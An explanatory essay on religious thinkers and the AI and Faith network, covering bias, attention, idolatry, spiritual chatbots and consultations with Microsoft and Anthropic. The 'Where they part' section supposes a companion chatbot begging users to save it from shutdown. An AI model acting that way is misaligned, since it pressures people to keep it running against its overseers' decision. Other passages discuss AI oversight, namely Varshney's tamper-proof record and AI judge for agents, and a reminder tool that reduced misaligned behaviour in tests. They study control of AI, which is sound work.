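Yasmin Ali had raised it four years earlier. Ali, a Muslim expert who founded a technology training company near Seattle, told Hellmann that she had seen news reports and heard stories from her community about AI tools that profiled marginalised people. China was already using facial recognition to watch its Uighur Muslim minority. Ali proposed bringing more kinds of people into software development. They could catch mistakes that a narrow group of programmers would miss, but this would do little to stop a government from profiling a minority on purpose.

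Malhotra gives an example of a mistake that Ali's remedy might catch. The swastika is a sign of good fortune for Hindus, Buddhists and Jains, who display it in their houses of worship. An AI system trained on Western writing will associate it with the Nazis, and a website may then remove a harmless religious post. A Hindu programmer would probably notice the problem before users did.

Hershock applies the term "existential risk" to people's everyday habit of looking at their phones. When an online service captures someone's attention, it collects data on what that person cares about. AI systems use the data to predict what will hold the person's attention next, and what they select gradually shapes what the person wants. Hershock argues that people who cannot control their attention cannot freely form intentions, so choice turns into compulsion. He expects these risks to become real within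 a decade or two.

Chaudhary worries more about who controls the machines. In the Qur'an, a man called al-Samiri persuades the people of Moses to melt down their gold and make a calf, which they worship because it seems to make a lowing sound. Chaudhary sees a parallel in companies that melt down humanity's art and writing to make chatbots. Al-Samiri could speak for the calf, so it didn't need a mind of its own to lead people astray.

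The Future of Life Institute published both of these essays, along with Kalman's. Only Kalman's comes close to the institute's own fear that people will lose control of AI. He compares the alignment problem to God's experience with humanity. God gave people commandments at Sinai, and the rest of the Hebrew Bible describes their many failures to follow them. Kalman hopes developers will feel "real trepidation" at attempting something similar. Brenner was undecided in 2023 about whether the threat was real, but he thought the fears held by AI's own creators were reason enough to pause.

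Cootsona, the executive director, joined Herzfeld at the March 2026 event and said he feared *Wall-E*, in which people lounge in easy chairs while machines run their lives, more than *The Terminator*. Herzfeld was more concerned about the water and fossil fuels that data centres consume. Some of the technical reasons she gave that evening for doubting AI's progress are already out of date, but her environmental argument doesn't depend on them. If anything, more capable AI would lead companies to build more data centres.

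### Stewardship, law and the right to refuse

In 2023, Brenner placed himself in the middle of the debate over AI. Shortly after the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay arguing that AI would save the world, Brenner told the Beatrice Institute there were "better saviors". He still expected AI to improve health care and help people with disabilities, provided that governments regulated it more than Andreessen wanted. He did not propose a particular law, so his position could cover anything from a few safety rules to strict licensing.

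He based this middle position on stewardship, the Christian duty to take good care of what God has entrusted to people. In one of Jesus's parables, a servant buries his master's money instead of using it, and the master throws him out. Brenner thought Christians who refused any involvement with AI would make the same mistake. But he also believed in the Fall, the teaching that people are prone to evil, so he expected them to use any powerful tool for bad as well as good.

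Brenner took his warning against idolatry from Isaiah 44, in which a man burns half a log to cook his food and keep warm, and carves the other half into a god. He saw the same danger in AI, which he thought was so useful that people would want it for everything and then let it run their lives.

Chaudhary is also worried about idols, but he puts more of the blame on the people who make and promote them. Brenner's story of the log involves only its foolish owner, while in the story of the golden calf, al-Samiri made the idol and led others to worship it. So besides self-restraint, Chaudhary wants individuals and whole communities to be able to refuse AI without suffering for it. For example, a patient who refused an AI diagnosis would need to be able to see a doctor without paying extra or waiting longer. That would be expensive, and hospitals would have to keep skills that AI might otherwise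 let them drop.

Howard welcomed the European Parliament's vote for the EU's AI Act on 14 June 2023 because the Act dealt with specific risks. He announced prematurely that the rules were in place. Parliament had only agreed its negotiating position, and the Act did not become law until 2024.

Varshney would rather build control into the AI agent itself. He proposes a permanent record of each agent's conduct that nobody can secretly alter, so that people can hold the agent to account. He also wants an internal judge, modelled on the all-knowing God within each living being in Vedānta. The judge would be a second AI model that has more information than the agent and scores its actions for their long-term effect on society as well as for finishing the task. The record could help investigators after something went wrong. The judge is harder to trust, because engineers would have to train it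 and it could miss the same problems the agent misses.

### Can a chatbot give spiritual advice?

In 2023, Brenner thought chatbots could help people with their first questions about faith. He expected some to find a machine safer than a pastor because they could turn it off. But he thought someone would have to send the chatbots "to seminary" by carefully choosing their religious training material. He wanted a separate system for each tradition, such as one for Catholics and another for Sunni Muslims, because he feared a general chatbot would blend their teachings into a new religion.

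Brenner's interviewer, Huizinga, pointed out that a Baptist who consulted only a Baptist chatbot might never have his beliefs challenged. Brenner liked the idea of using AI as a sparring partner that could explain how a Buddhist would see a question. That chatbot would also need to know about Buddhism, so his two suggestions are in tension.

Scott Lyon, another expert on AI and Faith's roster, is already working on something like Brenner's plan. He has built prototypes that draw on a denomination's own texts and commentaries. His company, Solace, supplies "AI spiritual agents", so he has a business interest in the answer.

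Herzfeld described a case at Upper House that should concern both men. Catholic Answers, an organisation that explains and defends Catholic teaching, created a chatbot called Father Justin, shown in a clerical collar, to answer questions about the faith. People began confessing their sins to it. It could not absolve them, since it was not a priest, and it could not guarantee confidentiality. Catholic Answers then dropped the title and called it Justin. The chatbot served a single tradition, as Brenner had recommended, but people took it for a priest, a problem that better training material would not have solved.

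She also doubted that a commercial chatbot would tell people hard truths. Companies make their products agreeable because they compete for users. The biblical prophets, by contrast, told the Israelites what they did not want to hear. Cootsona agreed that God often does not flatter people. A church could commission a less agreeable chatbot, but it would then have to persuade people to keep using it.

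Kalman expects AI to become part of Jewish study without taking it over. It can translate difficult texts and help beginners navigate them. But Jews traditionally study with a partner, as a religious act, and they value texts that have several meanings. A chatbot that quickly supplies one answer may undermine this kind of study. In an essay on pastoral care for AI and Faith, Steve Bowman, a Franciscan who works in the technology business, wrote that a chatbot can send comforting words but cannot keep vigil at a bedside. He was happy for AI to do the paperwork so that human carers could keep that vigil.

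### Where they part

If a company decided to shut down a companion chatbot and the chatbot begged its users to save it, Kalman's approach would give the plea some weight because the machine presents itself as a person. Navon would first want a reason to suspect that it was conscious. Varshney's account implies that nothing in the machine can suffer, and Chaudhary would probably ask who had designed it to beg. More evidence about how the chatbot works might narrow the disagreement between Kalman and Navon, but it probably wouldn't change the view of Varshney, whose objection is metaphysical.

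The disagreement about danger has more immediate consequences. If engineers solved alignment, AI systems would do what their makers intended, which would ease Kalman's fear of a creation that goes out of control. It would not ease Chaudhary's fear, because a perfectly obedient AI would give even more power to the few companies that own it. Hershock says that solving the technical problem would not be enough, since people's own wishes conflict and AI amplifies them.

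## Should religious traditions help decide how AI is built?

Brenner thinks they should, because religions have useful knowledge about the problems AI raises and because religious people are too numerous to leave out. Either reason could be enough on its own. Even if engineers could learn nothing from scripture, religious people make up most of the world's population and could still ask for a say in a technology they have to live with.

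### Brenner's two levers

Brenner thought religions had useful knowledge to offer because they have long dealt with questions similar to those AI raises. For example, an AI agent that moves money for its user raises a question about agency, because someone has to decide how much it may do without asking. If it replaces an accountant, people may ask what work is for besides wages. If it also gives advice, it needs some standard of truth.

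Brenner told the Beatrice Institute that secular ethicists usually believe in fairness and respect without explaining why everyone deserves them. He would like each side to say what it thinks a human being is, and then ask how the answer affects a product.

Brenner said that three-quarters of the world's people belong to five major religions. Lutz, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Good Faith Design*, put the share who identify with any religion at about 76 per cent, so his figure for five is probably a little high, but not by enough to weaken the argument.

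Brenner calls these believers the larger of two "levers". Companies have a commercial reason to please them because they buy and use the technology, and clergy they trust can speak for many of them at once. The other lever is the smaller group of believers who work inside technology companies, including many Hindu immigrants in the United States. These employees are "right there at the engine". AI and Faith reaches the first group through courses for churches and mosques, and the second through workshops for religious employees.

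Religious customers could influence companies more than individual engineers can, but that influence is hard to use. Companies would have to believe that these customers wanted the same thing and would give up a useful product to get it, and Brenner gave no example of a congregation that had done so. An engineer needs much less agreement to change a default setting. *Can Silicon Valley Find God?*, a July 2021 New York Times essay by Linda Kinstler, tells the story of Rob Barrett, a researcher at IBM in the 1990s. Barrett was choosing the default privacy settings for an early web browser feature, and his boss told him only to "do the right thing". He replied that he didn't know enough theology to be a good engineer and asked for leave to study the Old Testament. The story supports Brenner's belief that engineers make moral decisions with little guidance. But Barrett eventually left the industry,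 so he could no longer make those decisions there.

In 2023 Brenner had just read about Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic trains Claude with a "constitution", a written set of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. "But who made the constitution?" Brenner asked. He thought the rules shouldn't come only from big technology companies. Whoever writes such a document can affect millions of conversations, far more than an engineer can by choosing one privacy setting. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) gives part of the answer. Anthropic wrote the constitution itself and asked people from different fields and traditions to comment, but the company made the final decisions.

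### Old scriptures and new machines

In *Homo Deus*, Yuval Harari wrote that scriptures "don't have anything to say about genetic engineering or artificial intelligence". The better reply in AI and Faith's 2017 announcement was that religious thinkers had already worked on bioengineering, new drugs and human enhancement, which their scriptures don't mention either. The founders also pointed to the believers in Seattle's technology business, but that doesn't answer Harari's claim.

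Judges apply old laws to new inventions in much the same way. But a text provides less guidance when readers have to infer more from it. Brenner and Chaudhary, for example, drew different lessons from stories of idols.

Harari also wrote that traditional religions offer "no real alternative to liberalism", which is harder to answer because most secular liberals would also want to protect the values on the founders' list, such as dignity and privacy. Huizinga suggested to Brenner that religion might add the power to act on these values. Nearly everyone accepts them, she said, until there is a disagreement or something to lose, and she doubted that people could then find that power in themselves. This is partly a claim about behaviour, so researchers could test it by checking whether religious engineers refuse harmful work more often than their colleagues do. AI and Faith does not appear to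 have published such a comparison.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, doubts that religion is the best place to look for answers about AI ethics. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, she said Silicon Valley had naively expected to find universal principles of ethics. She said companies, having failed to find them, might now be using religion to deal with the grey areas, and she called the effort a distraction at best.

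Lutz and her co-authors claim more modestly that religion is an additional way of looking at technology, not a superior one. Brenner's case doesn't require religion to be the best source either. But companies have limited time and attention, so Chowdhury can still ask what they neglect while they talk to clergy. One rival source is human rights law. *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends it as the anchor for the constitution's undefined ethical terms. Human rights law has the advantage of agreed texts that believers and atheists can both cite.

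Rights law is less helpful in a case that Cootsona described in AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*. Anthropic was asking how Claude should respond to users in such despair that they might harm themselves. A Catholic suggested that Claude could remind the person that they are a child of God, made in God's image, who can find a way back through repentance. A Buddhist replied that the problem is attachment and that people have no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to combine the two, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that.

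Claude could ask which religion the user follows, if any. That would help it advise a Catholic or a Buddhist, but Anthropic would still have to choose what Claude tells everyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. But averaging Catholic and Buddhist advice might produce something that neither a Catholic nor a Buddhist would say.

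Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objects to the assumption behind such averages. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), he argued that people who treat religion as a rule book favour Judaism, Christianity and Islam, whose scriptures can be read that way. These people are likely to distort religions whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics. This counts against extracting principles from religions, but it is also a reason to talk to people who practise them. A Hindu priest could explain what a ritual does for a family, which an engineer wouldn't learn from a list of Hindu values.

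### Self-interest and the record of religion

Kinstler admired the members of AI and Faith she met, but she wrote that the mission of such groups was "admittedly also one of self-preservation", since they wanted to keep religions culturally relevant while technology changed the world. AI and Faith (2021) posted a notice about the essay that quoted several favourable passages, including the sentence immediately before the remark about self-preservation, but left out the remark itself. The omission is ordinary publicity, but it hides an objection worth answering.

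Kinstler partly answered it herself, since she also saw a humanistic project that could bring literary, classical and oral traditions into the discussion along with religious ones. People often give good advice that also serves their interests, as a doctors' association may when it argues for more hospitals. But self-interest is still a reason to check the advice, especially when religious leaders recommend that companies consult more religious leaders.

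She also found that the network had no prescriptions for how to build AI and no rigid policy goals. Its members opposed greater surveillance and inequality and wanted to take part in the conversation. This makes the network easy for a company to invite, but also easy to ignore, because nobody can accuse the company of rejecting a demand.

Brenner concedes the objection about religious conflict. He told the Beatrice Institute that many people would call sectarian religion the last thing they wanted in the debate, given its record "right up until current times". He said believers enter from "a position of equal corruption". They bring some wisdom, but their institutions don't necessarily behave better than others, though he believes faith can change individuals. He cited the American revival movement of the early 19th century in religion's favour, because it contributed to the campaigns against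 slavery and for women's equality.

Christians also defended slavery, so the example shows that religion can produce reformers, but not that it does so reliably. Lutz and her co-authors similarly admit that nearly all major religions have caused significant harm and that people have used them to justify exclusion and discrimination. Brenner's concession still leaves him a case for listening to religions, but that case would be a poor basis for letting them veto decisions. The people religions have excluded have at least as good a claim to be heard.

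### Access to Microsoft

In 2023 Huizinga said it had been "very, very difficult to get a seat at the table". She found this frustrating because Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had seemed in his book *Tools and Weapons* to invite the world's religions into the discussion.

Microsoft became more welcoming soon afterwards. In 2024 AI and Faith coordinated a "Morning at Microsoft", where leaders of the older American Protestant denominations met the company's Responsible AI leaders. In 2025 two of AI and Faith's advisors, Glen Weyl and Ben Olsen, launched Technology for Religious Empowerment, an initiative inside Microsoft that studies what religious communities want from technology. According to AI and Faith's *AIF Advisors Glen Weyl and Ben Olsen Receive Major Peacebuilders Award*, it grew out of the two men's long effort to bring a wider range of values into the company. The initiative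 resembles Brenner's smaller lever, but it is hard to tell whether the network influenced Microsoft or whether Microsoft employees had the idea themselves and brought in the network.

*Good Faith Design* was the initiative's first large study. Nina Lutz, a research intern, interviewed 48 people from 11 faiths for an average of almost two hours each. The participants tended to see secular assumptions in supposedly neutral technology. The researchers drew six values for designers from the interviews: wonder, humility, space, embodiedness, community and eternity. An engineer could act on "community" by having an app suggest meeting in person, but "eternity" would be harder to apply to a product. The team found more than half of the participants through its existing groups or academic contacts, and they included scholars, policy analysts and three venture capital investors. The study is therefore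 a better guide to the views of people who already think about religion and technology than to those of ordinary worshippers.

Microsoft also ran a workshop in which Seattle clergy tested AI models for harmful behaviour, drawing on their experience of helping people in crisis. Microsoft's *Technology for Religious Empowerment* reports that the clergy found new vulnerabilities, but it does not name them or report that anyone fixed them. If engineers did fix one, the workshop would have helped change a product, which would be more useful than another list of values.

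AI and Faith took part in a four-week hackathon in 2025, in which volunteer software developers worked on ideas from religious organisations. Brenner wrote in AI and Faith's *Community and Insights Shared in our Seattle Experts Dinner in September* that one proposal came from the network. Microsoft promised to keep working with AI and Faith, but neither organisation appears to have described a finished product. Microsoft calls its work with religious communities a "business imperative", which gives it a reason to continue, but also to listen more closely to requests for new features than to objections.

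### Anthropic's guests

Meetings with Anthropic in 2026 brought AI and Faith's experts closer to decisions about how a model should behave. On 30 and 31 March, Cootsona and 14 other Christian scholars, several of them from AI and Faith, met at least four of the company's staff in San Francisco. Brian Green, an AI and Faith expert who directs technology ethics at the Markkula Center, also took part in the talks. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, the aim was to help refine Claude's constitution. Cootsona was invited by email and Green through a friend of a friend, so Anthropic was consulting individuals more than their organisation.

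At dinner during a meeting in April, Navon sat beside Christopher Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, and concluded that Olah and his colleagues were relating to Claude "like a conscious being". Elizabeth Dias described the conversation in a New York Times article, which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). She interviewed 20 thinkers involved in Anthropic's efforts. By her account, the company wanted to learn from religious morality and also to raise the possibility that AI is conscious. Many guests arrived sceptical and left ready to take that possibility seriously, and at least a few were converts. Influence therefore ran both ways, and the guests' changes of mind are easier to document than any change in Claude.

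Anthropic says it has talked to more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and hopes the conversations "might inform" Claude's constitution, its training and the behaviour the company tests. It doesn't want Claude to adopt any one tradition's worldview.

Anthropic has described one experiment that came out of these talks. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. The company then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before an action with serious consequences. When researchers made the tool part of Claude's decision process, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. They had not yet worked out how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from the pause. They could test this by comparing the tool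 with one that makes Claude pause and then returns an irrelevant sentence.

This is the best evidence that the consultations changed anything technical. But Anthropic does not credit the idea to clergy or to AI and Faith, and it has not said that the tool is in the version of Claude that customers use.

Confidentiality makes further influence hard to check. Many participants signed agreements not to reveal unpublished research, and people at Cootsona's meeting could report what was said but not who said it. In Christian Daily International's *Beware of trusting AI, we cannot afford to outsource our thinking*, Dennis Petri argued from a Christian perspective that how Anthropic consulted religious leaders mattered more than what it asked them.

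Participants were generally more favourable. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Business Report (2026) that a year earlier she would not have said Anthropic cared about religious ethics, but "that's changed". Green rejected the charge of "ethics washing", the use of ethical talk to improve a company's image, because religious thinkers would quickly spot insincerity. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may be more useful to judge companies by their actions and the incentives in their business model. Her test is better here because sincere people can listen carefully and still change nothing. Green himself said the participants had wondered what to do with the information they had gathered.

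Cootsona came away hopeful but doubted that AI decisions are made in any one place. He also asked whether religious advisors had enough ethical and technical skill to make flawless decisions if a company did everything they said.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent representatives to another meeting that spring, the first Faith-AI Covenant roundtable in New York. The Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation that works on problems such as extremism and human trafficking, arranged it. IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable* lists many participants but not AI and Faith, though the list is incomplete. Joanna Shields, a former technology executive who helped to lead the project, wants it to produce principles that companies will follow. Principles would be a more definite result than conversation, but a company that adopted them voluntarily could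 still abandon them.

Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, thinks such discussions start too late, because participants assume that companies will build these systems and ask only how to make the results good. Religious leaders who accept that assumption can improve a chatbot's answer to a grieving widow, but they have given up the chance to ask whether she should be talking to a chatbot.

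### Who pays, and who advises

The Future of Life Institute, which funds the courses for churches and mosques, wants to stop some AI development and runs public campaigns under the slogan "Fighting for a human future". The Institute for Security and Technology said at the launch that the project "aligns with" two of the funder's programmes, one of them devoted to religion. Time's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that when two evangelical leaders sent President Trump a letter about AI in 2025, representatives of the Future of Life Institute passed it to journalists.

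Even a fifth of the grant for the courses would exceed AI and Faith's revenue for 2024. But the Murdock trust provides most of the money for Cootsona's post as director, so the job doesn't depend on pleasing the Future of Life Institute.

None of this shows that the institute dictates what AI and Faith teaches, but a funder can have plenty of influence just by choosing what to pay for. A congregation might have preferred a course on children's use of chatbots or on losing a job, but this donor was offering money for AI safety. AI and Faith did publish Howard's attack on the institute's call for a pause, but that was in 2023, two years before the grant. The courses are a fairer test now, and because they are free, anyone can check whether they present Howard's doubts about extinction as seriously as the funder's fears.

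Microsoft's influence gets less attention because it comes through people instead of a grant. Weyl advises AI and Faith on strategy while helping to lead Microsoft's work with religious groups. AI and Faith called that work an "innovative bridge" between the industry and religious leaders, so it was praising work its own advisors were involved in. Their knowledge of the company is valuable, but AI and Faith would need someone else to judge whether Microsoft had acted on what the clergy told it.
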